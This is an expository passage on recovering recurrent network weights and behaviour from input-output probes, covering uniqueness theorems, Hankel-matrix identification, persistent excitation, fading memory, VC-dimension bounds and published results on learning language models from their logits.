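Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet the conditions on A, B and C with probability one.

For functions such as tanh and arctan, Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the conditions on B but replace those on the outputs and on controllability with *observability*. A network is observable if, for any two different initial states, some input sequence gives different outputs. They also treat the initial state as unknown. Under the conditions on B, a network's behaviour determines its weights and initial state, up to reordering and sign flips, among networks with no more neurons than it has, if and only if it is observable.

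One direction is easy to see. If two initial states always give the same outputs, two networks with the same weights behave identically when each starts from one of these states. But Albertini and Sontag point out in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* that no reordering or sign flip can turn one state into the other without changing B.

*State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Albertini and Sontag, 1992) gives a simple test for observability. First, every neuron must affect the output, either directly or through other neurons. This can be checked by listing the neurons with a nonzero output weight, then repeatedly adding every neuron that feeds one on the list until the list stops growing. Second, zero must be the only hidden state that both A and C map to zero. Suppose A is zero and the output is the sum of two neurons. The initial state (1, −1) gives an output of zero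 and has no effect on later steps, so it can't be distinguished from (0, 0). The behaviour still determines the weights here, but not the initial state.

Nonlinearity makes observability easier to achieve. Suppose each of two neurons feeds only itself, with weight 1, and the output is the sum of their states. In a linear network, the initial states (0, 0) and (1, −1) always give the same outputs. In a tanh network with input weights 1 and 2, an input of 0.5 gives an output of 1.224 from the first state and 0.905 from the second.

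### How the proof works

Suppose two networks meet all six conditions and have the same behaviour. Feed each of them a single input u. If b_i is row i of B and c_i is column i of C, the output is

c_1 σ(b_1·u) + … + c_n σ(b_n·u).

The proof depends on the functions σ(b_i·u) being linearly independent, which means that a weighted sum of them is zero for every u only if all its coefficients are zero. For a network with one input and one output, we can show this using the derivatives of σ at zero. We first flip signs so that every b_i is positive, then suppose that c_1 σ(b_1 u) + … + c_n σ(b_n u) = 0 for every u. Differentiating k times at u = 0 gives c_1 b_1^k + … + c_n b_n^k = 0 for every k at which the k-th derivative of σ is nonzero. For large k, the term with the largest b_i would outweigh all the others unless its c_i were zero, so that c_i must be zero. Removing that term and repeating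 the argument shows that every c_i is zero. This argument doesn't work for a polynomial σ, which has only finitely many nonzero derivatives at zero.

Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives zero for every u, so all the terms must cancel. A term can cancel only against one from the other network with the same b_i and c_i, or with both negated. The networks therefore have the same number of neurons, and they have the same B and C after reordering and sign flips.

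To find A, feed in a tiny input εv, then j zeros, then an ordinary input u. Assume that σ has slope 1 at zero, as tanh does. The hidden state is about εBv after the first step, and each zero multiplies it by A, so it is about εA^jBv when u arrives. Compared with a run in which the first input is zero, the output changes by about

ε[c_1 σ′(b_1·u)w_1 + … + c_n σ′(b_n·u)w_n], where w = A·A^jBv.

The functions σ′(b_i·u) are also linearly independent, so the outputs determine w. With j = 0, this shows that ABv is the same for both networks. With j = 1, A·ABv is the same, and so on. The two recurrent matrices therefore have the same effect on Bv, ABv, …, A^(n−1)Bv. By controllability, these vectors span the whole space as v varies, so the matrices are equal.

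### Why n + 1 steps are enough

The longest sequence in this proof has n + 1 steps, made up of one tiny input, n − 1 zeros and one final input. Albertini and Sontag don't state a horizon, but their proof implies one. If two networks in the class have n neurons each and give the same outputs on all sequences of n + 1 steps, they have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips, so they give the same outputs on sequences of every length.

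Combining this with the finite-probe theorem removes the limit on the horizon. A network with n neurons, m inputs and p outputs has q = n² + nm + np weights. For an analytic σ such as tanh, the outputs on 2q + 1 random sequences of n + 1 steps determine the outputs on every sequence of that length. For networks in the class, they therefore also determine the weights and the outputs at all later steps. With 32 neurons, six inputs and six outputs, q is 1,408, so 2,817 sequences of 33 steps are enough. An upper bound on n works too, because a smaller network behaves like a larger one with unused neurons.

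If every neuron in a tanh network feeds an output directly, two steps are enough. The first input, u_1, shifts the argument of each tanh at the second step by some amount s_i. The functions tanh(b_i·u + s_i) with different shifts are linearly independent too, so the outputs determine the shifts. These shifts form the vector A tanh(Bu_1), and varying u_1 gives all of A without using controllability.

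If a neuron affects the output only through other neurons, its signal takes more steps to get there. The worst case is a line of n neurons in which only the first feeds the output and each of the others feeds the one before it. The last neuron's connection to itself first affects the output at step n + 1. Even then, n + 1 steps are enough, as long as the rows of B meet their two conditions. *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) similarly requires, for networks that start at rest, that the measurements continue until every weight has affected the output at least once.

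This horizon depends on the number of neurons, whereas the horizon for automata depends on the number of states. At 32 bits per neuron, 32 neurons can have up to 2^1024 states. The horizon can be this short only because the theorem assumes that the experimenter can choose any real input and read every output exactly.

### Recovering a one-neuron network

Consider a network with one neuron, recurrent weight a = 0.5, input weight b = 1 and output weight c = 2. The experimenter feeds in 1 and then 0, resets the network, and feeds in 2. The outputs are 1.523 and 0.727 in the first run and 1.928 in the second.

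The two first-step outputs give

c tanh(b) = 1.523 and c tanh(2b) = 1.928.

Since tanh(2b) = 2 tanh(b)/(1 + tanh²(b)), dividing the second equation by the first gives 1.266 = 2/(1 + tanh²(b)). So tanh²(b) is 0.580 and tanh(b) is 0.762 or −0.762. The solutions are b = 1, c = 2 and the same pair with both signs flipped, b = −1, c = −2.

After the inputs 1 and 0, the output is c tanh(a tanh(b)) = 0.727. With b = 1 and c = 2, this gives tanh(0.762a) = 0.3635, so 0.762a = 0.381 and a = 0.5. The flipped version gives the same a, because flipping a neuron reverses the sign of its connection to itself twice, which leaves it unchanged. Two sequences are enough here, whereas the general theorem uses seven for a network with three weights.

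### How noise can make the weights unrecoverable

The size of the inputs matters a great deal if the outputs contain errors. Compare the first outputs of this network with those of one that has b = 2 and c = 1:

| Input | b = 1, c = 2 | b = 2, c = 1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.019999 | 0.019997 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1993 | 0.1974 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 1.523 | 0.964 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

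For small z, tanh(z) is about z − z³/3, so the output is about bcu − b³cu³/3. The first term depends only on the product bc, which is 2 for both networks. An experimenter therefore needs the second term to determine b and c separately, and that term shrinks with the cube of the input. The two networks' outputs differ by about 2u³.

If each output has a random error of about 0.001, about 250,000 repetitions at input 0.01 are needed to make the error in the average as small as the difference. At input 1, a single reading is enough. But an input can also be too large. At input 10, tanh has levelled off, so the output is almost exactly c if b is positive. If two networks both have c = 2, but one has b = 1 and the other has b = 2, their outputs at this input differ by only 8 × 10⁻⁹.

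Some weights are hard to recover whatever the input. For example, a network of two neurons with input weights 1 and 1.001 and no recurrent connections behaves almost the same with output weights of 1 and 1 as with 11 and −9. The outputs differ by less than 0.0045 on every input. Exact outputs would determine the weights, because the two input weights differ slightly, but an error of 0.01 in the outputs would make the weights practically impossible to recover from a few readings.

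Query algorithms for attention layers can also be sensitive to small errors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers a single head exactly with about d² queries, where d is the length of a token's vector. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends recovery to several heads, but with four heads and d = 3, rounding the outputs to standard 64-bit numbers reduced the algorithm's success rate from 100% to 1%.

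### What stays hidden

Outside the generic class, much of a network can remain undetermined even when its outputs are known perfectly. If a neuron has no path to the output, for example, no probe can show whether it responds strongly to the input or stays near zero.

Such redundancy is a particular concern in networks that are larger than their task requires. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that one function can have many weight settings, each with its own hidden activations. An interpretability researcher therefore can't infer from the outputs alone which neurons are active, unless the network is known to have no redundant neurons. *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs* (2019) uses this freedom in the weights to look for networks that behave exactly like ordinary ones but have a unitary recurrent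 matrix, which preserves the length of the hidden vector.

### LSTMs and other extensions

These theorems don't cover LSTMs. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) explains that LSTMs and GRUs both multiply their old state by a forget gate and then add new content. The gate's value depends on the input and the hidden state, so the update doesn't have the form σ(Ah + Bu). Albertini and Sontag allow an extra term Dh_{t-1} if the slope of σ approaches zero for large inputs, but D must be a fixed diagonal matrix, and an LSTM's forget gate can change at every step.

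LSTMs have the same two kinds of symmetry. We can flip a unit's sign by negating the incoming weights and biases of its candidate value (the new content for its memory cell), then negating every weight that carries its output, including those back into its own gates and candidate. The memory cell and the output change sign, but the gates keep their values. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) uses the same principle to build LSTMs that respond correctly to mirrored body poses. The gates must not change sign, because they multiply the cell.

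For the two-layer LSTMs of Herrmann and colleagues, sign flips raise the number of equivalent weight settings from about 7 × 10^70 to 10^90. The doubled biases add a continuous family of equivalent settings. The theorems for simple networks don't settle whether a typical LSTM has any others.

Stacking layers causes a separate difficulty because the second layer receives no external input directly, so its rows in B are zero. Albertini and Dai Pra listed this case as an open problem, but they extended the theory to networks in which a nonlinear part and a linear part feed each other. Under suitable conditions, the behaviour determines the nonlinear part up to reordering and sign flips, and the linear part up to any invertible change of basis.

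The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a 2002 result by Kimura for tanh recurrent networks alongside the work of Albertini and Sontag. In *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, Defourneau and Petreczky (2019) largely avoid conditions on the weight matrices. They use the fact that the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh² to rewrite a continuous-time network with finitely many input values as a system of polynomial equations. They then derive conditions under which no smaller network has the same behaviour, but having the fewest possible neurons does not guarantee unique weights.

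## Which input sequences reveal a network's memory

The proof that behaviour determines the weights of simple networks uses a tiny input followed by zeros, so that only the network's memory carries the signal forward. In a linear network, a single input followed by zeros reveals the entire behaviour, whatever the input's size.

### One pulse and 2n outputs

Take a linear network h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bu_t, y_t = Ch_t, with one input, one output and h_0 = 0. Feed in a 1 and then zeros. B writes the pulse into the hidden state, every later step multiplies the state by A, and C reads it out, so the output k steps after the pulse is g_k = CA^kB. Engineers call these outputs the *impulse response*. Any other input sequence is a series of scaled and delayed pulses, and a linear network adds up its responses to them:

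y_t = g_0u_t + g_1u_{t-1} + … + g_{t-1}u_1.

The impulse response never ends, but if the network has at most n neurons, the first 2n values fix the rest. Suppose two such networks agree on those values. Running them side by side and subtracting the outputs gives a linear network with 2n neurons, whose impulse response begins with 2n zeros. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the 2n-th power of its recurrent matrix is a weighted sum of the lower powers, so each value of the response is a fixed weighted sum of the 2n values before it. After 2n zeros, every later value must also be zero. (The bound of 2n − 1 symbols for automata came from joining two machines in the same way.)

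For example, suppose a network with two neurons outputs 0, 0.4, 0.56 and 0.604. Each value is a fixed combination of the previous two, g_{k+2} = p·g_{k+1} + q·g_k. The first three values give 0.56 = 0.4p, so p = 1.4, but they don't determine q. The fourth gives 0.604 = 1.4 × 0.56 + 0.4q, so q = −0.45. The next output must be 1.4 × 0.604 − 0.45 × 0.56 = 0.5936. The outputs follow the formula 0.9^k − 0.5^k because one neuron keeps 90% of its value at each step, the other keeps 50%, and the output is the difference.

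### Counting the states that matter

The experimenter doesn't need to know the number of neurons exactly. Arranging the impulse response in a table, with each row starting one step later than the row above, gives its *Hankel matrix*:

| Row starts at | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g_0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| g_1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.604 |
| g_2 | 0.56 | 0.604 | 0.5936 |

The third row is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. All the rows are combinations of the first two, however large the table grows, so its rank is 2. A third neuron that no input reaches, or that has no effect on the output, would leave the rank at 2. *Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020) gives the underlying theorem, Rudolf Kalman's proof that a linear network is the smallest with its behaviour if and only if it is controllable and observable, and that it is then unique up to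 a change of basis. The Hankel rank is the size of that smallest network. The Ho–Kalman algorithm splits the table into two factors and computes A, B and C from them. *Learning clusters of partially observed linear dynamical systems* (2025) explains that this works if the table has at least n rows and n columns.

Measurement errors nearly always give the table full rank, so the experimenter has to decide which part of the table is noise. *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) does this with a threshold on the singular values, which measure how far a matrix is from having a lower rank. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the errors should be smaller than the smallest nonzero singular value of the true table. Even then, long predictions can be very inaccurate. Rounding the four outputs to 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 changes the coefficients to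 1.5 and −0.75. The resulting formula predicts 0 at k = 6, where the true response is 0.516.

### From pulses to symbols

The Hankel matrix of a network that reads symbols has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v. Each entry is f(uv), the network's output after reading u and then v. The table that L\* builds is a finite piece of this matrix, and L\* counts the table's distinct rows. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) instead uses the rank of the Hankel matrix, which equals the number of states in the smallest *weighted automaton* with the same behaviour as the network. A weighted automaton's hidden state is a vector with one number per state, and reading a symbol multiplies this vector by that symbol's matrix.

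The number of distinct rows can be very different from the rank. If a network outputs f(u), the number of a's in the string u, then prefixes with different numbers of a's have different rows, so an ordinary automaton would need infinitely many states. But f(uv) = f(u) + f(v), so every row is a linear combination of two rows, and a weighted automaton needs only two states. A network that outputs 1 on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ and 0 on all others has infinite rank, because the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on, with the columns for b, bb, bbb and so on, form an infinite table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

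Li and colleagues prove that weighted automata are equivalent to linear second-order networks, a type of recurrent network in which every input number multiplies every hidden number. Given n suitable prefixes and n suitable suffixes, an experimenter can recover the network by probing it with each prefix followed by each suffix, both directly and with each possible symbol in between. This takes about (p + 1)n² probes for an alphabet of p symbols.

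Finding suitable prefixes can be the hard part. *Realization Theory of Stochastic Jump-Markov Linear Systems* (2014) notes that using all words up to a length greater than n is enough, but the number of words grows exponentially with n. For example, a network might output 1 on a single secret sequence of 42 symbols and 0 on everything else. Its rank is 43, one for each place where the sequence can be cut, yet a table built from prefixes and suffixes of up to 20 symbols contains only zeros. Low rank helps the experimenter extend what the probes have already found, but doesn't make the secret sequence easier to find.

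### Low rank in language models

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, define the rank of a language model from the table of probabilities of each continuation after each history. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random between S hidden states and emits a symbol from each, has rank at most S. For each query, the experimenter chooses any history and gets back one random continuation. Liu and Moitra prove that the number of queries needed to learn a close approximation grows only polynomially with the rank, the alphabet size, the sequence length and the accuracy required. The main difficulty was that errors can grow exponentially along the sequence, because generating each new symbol involves another estimated matrix. Their algorithm prevents this by correcting its estimate after every symbol.

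Real language models have something like a low rank in their logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables with up to 10,000 histories and as many "futures", which are further pieces of text. Each entry is the logit of a possible next token after the model has read a history and then a future. If all the futures are empty, the rank can't exceed the length of the model's internal vector for a token, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains. This limit doesn't apply to longer futures.

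Golowich and colleagues prove that a model's table has rank at most d exactly when a recurrence with d hidden numbers can reproduce the model. In this recurrence, each token multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton, but the matrices may also change with position. Assuming low rank therefore restricts the class of networks, and an experimenter can partly check this assumption from outputs alone.

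They checked it on OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training. When α is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the table is. When α is below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. Because 0.536 is only just above 0.5, the relative error would fall as the rank to the power −0.036 if the power law continued indefinitely, and halving the error would take more than 200 million times the rank.

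Golowich and colleagues' approximation is still good enough to generate text. They wrote the logits for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for other prompts, then used the same weights to generate a continuation while querying the model only on the other prompts. This worked even when the other prompts were shuffled nonsense. Over 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. However, to find the weights, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by nonsense continuations.

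In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that polynomially many queries are enough to learn a model of approximately low rank. They assume that the experimenter can send any token sequence and receive the logits of all possible next tokens, which is more than a plain chat window provides. The experimenter must be able to choose the inputs, because even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable from random samples.

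The theorem requires the approximation error to fall as a large power of the rank d. Golowich and colleagues found that the error for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell only as about d^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover the models that inspired it. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 imitation of a very small story-writing model. The imitation produces readable but odd sentences, such as one in which an upset baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

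### One long run without a reset

All these methods reset the network before each probe. Without a reset, the experimenter has a single run from an unknown hidden state and has to choose an input that keeps revealing something new.

In the example with decay rates 0.9 and 0.5, any three consecutive steps satisfy

y_{t+2} = 1.4y_{t+1} − 0.45y_t + 0.4u_{t+1}.

The experimenter must find this equation from the record. A constant input isn't enough, because u_{t+1} and u_{t+2} are always equal, so an equation ending in 0.4u_{t+2} fits just as well. That equation belongs to a different network, which responds one step sooner. If the run begins after the network has settled, a constant input of 1 produces an output of 8 at every step, as would a device that multiplies its input by 8. A sine wave is only slightly better. The settled output is another sine wave of the same frequency, whose height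 and delay provide two numbers, but the general equation for two neurons has four coefficients.

If the network had been reset first, a constant input would have revealed its memory, because switching the input on is a change. The differences between successive outputs would then be the impulse response.

An input is *persistently exciting* of order K if the only fixed weighted sum of K consecutive inputs that stays zero throughout the run is the one with all weights zero. A constant has order 1, because u_{t+1} − u_t = 0. A sine wave of frequency ω has order 2, because u_{t+2} − 2cos(ω)u_{t+1} + u_t = 0. Yang and Lee (2026), in *A note on input signal generators*, point out that K/2 different frequencies give order K if K is even, and prove that 2K − 1 random numbers give order K with probability one.

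Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved what engineers now call Willems' fundamental lemma. Suppose a controllable linear system has n hidden numbers and its input is persistently exciting of order n + L. Then every window of L inputs and outputs that the system can produce is a sum of scaled L-step windows from the record. An experimenter can therefore predict outputs without working out A, B or C, by finding a combination of recorded windows that matches the recent past and the planned inputs and then reading off the outputs.

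Windows of n + 1 steps are long enough to contain the equation, so order 2n + 1 is enough to determine the behaviour. The example needs order 5 and a run of at least nine steps, whereas four outputs are enough after a reset. With m inputs, the minimum length is (n + L)(m + 1) − 1.

Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, prove the converse, that an input chosen in advance must have order n + L to work for every controllable system and every starting state. However, Yang and Lee show that order n + 1 is enough for almost all systems with one input and one output, from almost all starting states. For n = 2, seven steps of a sine wave plus a constant are usually enough.

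Adaptive probing shortens the run further. In *The shortest experiment for linear system identification*, Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda (2024) choose each input based on the earlier outputs and show that this gives the shortest possible experiments. If the experimenter can read the hidden state directly, the method in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) needs only n + m steps for n neurons and m inputs. With 32 neurons and six inputs, that is 38 steps, compared with the 230 needed to guarantee success when the input is fixed in advance.

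### Why excitation is not enough for nonlinear networks

The fundamental lemma has some nonlinear extensions. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) covers systems in which finitely many functions of the hidden state evolve linearly. *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems?* (2022) lists a version for bilinear systems, where inputs multiply hidden values, and approximate versions based on kernel regression. Tanh networks and LSTMs generally don't meet the assumptions of the exact versions.

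An input sequence can be long and varied and still miss part of a network's behaviour. One example is a single neuron with the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + u_t), whose output is its hidden value. With zero input, the neuron stays at 0.9575 or −0.9575 if it starts there, so it can store one bit indefinitely. Such a neuron is called a *latch*. If it starts at 0.9575 and every input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its hidden value never falls below 0.80. Even if the input is persistently exciting of any order, the recorded data will not show how the network behaves at negative hidden values.

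Each neuron in a radial-basis-function network responds only to states near its own centre, so a run provides information only about the neurons along its path. Control engineers who use these networks therefore guarantee accuracy only in the region the system visits. Earlier guarantees required the system to keep retracing its path, but Yuan, Zhou and Fu (2026) prove in *Extended Deterministic Learning under Local Finite-Time Excitation* that a single finite stretch of sufficiently varied movement is enough to learn an unknown nonlinear function accurately in that region.

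### How long a probe has to be if memory fades

Some networks forget where they started. Suppose that whenever two copies of a network receive the same inputs, the difference between their hidden states shrinks at every step by at least a factor λ, where λ is below 1. After k steps, at most λ^k of the difference remains. Reducing it to a fraction ε takes

k = ln(ε)/ln(λ)

steps, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, that is 44 steps if λ = 0.9 and 459 if λ = 0.99.

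A network of this kind has *fading memory*. With λ = 0.9, its hidden state after a million inputs is almost the same as if the experimenter had reset it and fed in only the last 44. The two states differ by at most 1% of the largest possible difference. If two networks both forget at this rate and agree on all probes of 44 steps, they nearly agree on sequences of every length. This limits how long the probes need to be, but there may still be arbitrarily many of them.

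Fading memory can also replace a reset, since any 44 inputs act as an approximate homing sequence. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to recorded data with unknown starting states and ignored the errors in the first 25 steps. After 25 steps, about 7% of an initial difference would remain at λ = 0.9, but 78% would remain at λ = 0.99.

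The latch doesn't have fading memory. An initial input of 1 or −1 sends it towards 0.9575 or −0.9575, and if all later inputs are zero, the difference between the two cases never disappears, so no fixed number of recent inputs is enough to predict the output. An experimenter could easily miss this, because two copies on the same side converge. If both have settled near 0.9575 and the inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the difference between them is multiplied by 0.72 or less at each step.

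A counter, h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t, never forgets either, because its impulse response is 1 at every step. An LSTM's memory cell behaves similarly when its forget gate is close to 1.

But long probes aren't always necessary to identify a network with a long memory. The latch meets the conditions of Albertini and Sontag's theorem, so exact outputs on two-step sequences determine its behaviour within that class. Two outputs after a pulse are enough to identify the counter among linear networks with one neuron. With such short probes, however, small errors matter far more. If the experimenter reads the second output as 0.999 instead of 1, the resulting model loses about 4% of the count after 44 steps and more than 99% after 5,000.

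### Networks that have to forget

Ordinary LSTMs and GRUs are not guaranteed to have fading memory. Engineers who need that guarantee have usually added a training penalty that pushes the weights towards values that ensure it. De Carli and colleagues look for designs that have fading memory whatever their weights.

A recurrent network can have two kinds of stability. *Input-to-state stability* limits the size of the hidden state to a fading contribution from the starting state plus amounts that depend on the largest input and the biases. *Incremental* input-to-state stability limits the difference between the states of two copies of the network to a fading contribution from their initial difference plus an amount that depends on how much their inputs differ. If the inputs are the same, the copies' states must converge, so this second property is the one that makes finite probes sufficient.

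The Chaos-Free Network, an existing gated design, always has the first property. It has the second if its weights satisfy an additional condition. The networks that De Carli and colleagues trained without a penalty consistently failed to meet this condition, but they may still forget, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Their own design, the Decoupled-Gate Network, always has both properties. Each layer updates its hidden state by

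h_t = f_t · tanh(h_{t-1}) + i_t · c_t,

where the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the new content c_t depend only on the layer's current input. In a single layer, two copies that receive the same inputs have the same gates and the same new content, so subtracting one update from the other removes the second term. Tanh never increases a difference, and the forget gate multiplies what remains by a number below 1.

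The largest value that the forget gate can take therefore serves as λ. If the weighted sum going into the gate never exceeds 2.2, the gate stays at or below about 0.9, and probes of 44 steps are enough for 1% accuracy. If the sum can reach 4.6, the gate can reach 0.99, and the probes must be about 460 steps long. An experimenter who knows only a limit on the weights and inputs can calculate the required length before running any probes. The calculation is more complicated with several layers, because each layer can settle only after the layer below it has settled.

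This design can't work as a latch or keep an exact count indefinitely, so it doesn't suit tasks that need either. De Carli and colleagues tested it on models of a chemical reactor and a four-tank system, and report that it retains the modelling ability of standard designs.

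## Random inputs and guarantees that hold only on average

Choosing good probes requires knowledge of the class and often a long search. An experimenter can avoid both by drawing input sequences at random, for example from the sequences that people will feed the network in use. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the outputs show how the network behaves on most inputs of that kind but not on every input.

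### How many random probes a finite list needs

Take a list of n candidates and an unknown target network. Call a candidate bad if it differs from the target on more than a fraction ε of inputs, where each input counts according to how often the distribution produces it. One random probe fails to expose a given bad candidate with probability below 1 − ε, so N independent probes all fail with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The list has at most n bad candidates, so the chance that any of them matches all the answers is at most n·e^(−εN). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

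N ≥ (1/ε) ln(n/δ).

For the 216 formal languages with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(216/0.05) is 8.371, so 838 random probes are enough. With probability at least 95% over the draw of the probes, every candidate that matches all 838 answers differs from the target on at most 1% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. Several candidates may match, and the experimenter doesn't learn which inputs they get wrong.

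The 215 fixed probes from the splitting tree would identify the language exactly, so random probing uses more probes and achieves less. In return, the experimenter doesn't have to search for inputs on which candidates disagree. The target doesn't have to be on the list either, because the derivation never uses that assumption. If the target is missing, any candidate that survives is still within 1% of it, and perhaps none survives. (Adaptive probing gave no such protection in the experiments of Khanzadeh and colleagues.)

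The number of probes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the candidate list. If the list contains all 2^440,512 settings of a language LSTM's 32-bit weights, about 30.5 million random sequences are needed for the same ε and δ. That is far more than the analytic theorem's 27,533, but this guarantee holds for token sequences and rounded outputs, which the analytic theorem doesn't cover.

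### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If the list is infinite, so is ln(n/δ). But the experimenter only needs to count the different patterns of answers that the class can produce on the probes. Suppose each network answers yes or no. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to them, some network in the class gives exactly those answers. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If this dimension is d, the class produces at most (eN/d)^d of the 2^N conceivable patterns on N inputs, provided N is at least d.

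In the toy class with an adjustable gain g, the second output on the probe (1, x) is positive if tanh(x) is above 0.642·g. The class shatters any single probe whose threshold falls inside the range of g. It can't shatter two, because a network whose output is positive at the smaller x also has a positive output at the larger one, so its VC dimension is 1. The sign of sin(wu) has infinite VC dimension, although w is a single weight. Three exact readings identify w, but if the experimenter sees only signs, no number of random probes is enough for every distribution.

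The proof that a finite VC dimension helps uses a hypothetical second batch of N random probes. A bad network that matches the target on the first batch will probably differ from it on at least εN/2 probes in the second. If each probe in the first batch is paired with one in the second, swapping the members of each pair at random doesn't change their distribution, and the chance that all the differences land in the second batch is at most 2^(−εN/2). This bound falls exponentially with N, while a finite VC dimension means that the number of patterns on the 2N probes grows only as a power of N. For large N, it is therefore unlikely that any bad network matches the target on the whole first batch.

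Sarangi and colleagues work out constants for this argument, which give

N ≥ (6/ε)(d ln(12e/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

For the toy class, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the general bound gives 7,068 probes. This is more than necessary, because a probe close to the true threshold on each side is enough, and 369 random probes achieve that with the same confidence.

*Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Koiran and Sontag, bounds the VC dimension of networks that read one number per step and answer yes or no at the end. In the bounds, w is the number of weights, including any adjustable initial state, and k is the length of the input sequence. The lower bounds apply to the worst architecture of a given size.

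| Type of neuron | VC dimension, ignoring constant factors |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | at most w log k |
| Threshold (output 0 or 1) | at least w log(k/w), and at most the smaller of wk log(wk) and w² + w log(wk) |
| Nonlinear polynomial | wk |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | between wk and w²k |
| Standard sigmoid | between wk and w⁴k² |

For feedforward networks, bounds of this kind depend only on w. In a recurrent network, doubling the length of the sequences can double the number of random probes required, even though the number of weights stays the same. In the analytic theorem, the number of probes didn't depend on the horizon.

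The dependence on length arises because one real number can hold any number of binary digits, and a recurrent network can read out one digit per step. Suppose the hidden state starts at 0.1011 in binary. At each step the network doubles the number and removes the leading digit, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. If the network outputs the digit removed when a signal arrives, four probes with the signal at step 1, 2, 3 or 4 produce 1, 0, 1 and 1. Other starting numbers produce every other combination of outputs, so one adjustable number shatters four probes, and with sequences of length k it shatters about k. Koiran and Sontag's lower bound for sigmoid networks uses many such numbers in parallel.

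On a computer, this growth has to stop. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different networks, so a network with w weights of 32 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 32w, however long the sequences are. For networks of n threshold neurons whose inputs come from a finite set, Koiran and Sontag prove that the dimension is at most of order wn + w log w, regardless of the sequence length k. Such a network has at most 2^n states, and longer sequences only reuse the same transitions.

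### Approximate identification of ReLU networks

No finite set of probes identifies every ReLU network exactly, because a narrow hat can fit between the probes. But a hat that random probes keep missing affects few inputs. Sarangi and colleagues turn this into a theorem for feedforward networks with ReLU hidden neurons and a linear output layer. They assume that

- the layer widths are fixed, and the inputs and weights lie in compact sets;
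- the experimenter draws the probes independently from one distribution, which can be any distribution on the inputs;
- the outputs are exact.

Let q be the number of weights, L the number of layers and H the number of hidden neurons. If

N ≥ (6/ε)(qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any network in the class that matches the target on all N probes differs from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. If no network in the class has an output larger than B, the root-mean-square difference is at most 2B√ε.

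The smallest network that can make a hat has one input, three hidden neurons and one output, so q = 10, L = 2 and H = 3. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 141,000 probes. Recording the hidden neurons as well removes the factor L and lowers this to about 63,000. The bound on the root-mean-square difference is proportional to √ε, so the difference can still be as large as 0.2B at ε = 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01B requires ε = 0.000025 and about 85 million probes for a network with ten weights. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer probes would probably be enough.

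A recurrent ReLU network that runs for T steps computes the same function as a feedforward one with roughly T layers. A version of the theorem therefore holds for any fixed T, but it requires more probes as T grows.

### When random inputs miss the behaviour

Everything so far measures error on the probing distribution, and a small error there can mean very little. For example, the shortest string in the language with offsets 2, 1 and 3 is abbbccdddd. A uniformly random string of ten letters from a, b, c and d matches it with probability 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million. The chance that 838 such strings include it is 0.08%.

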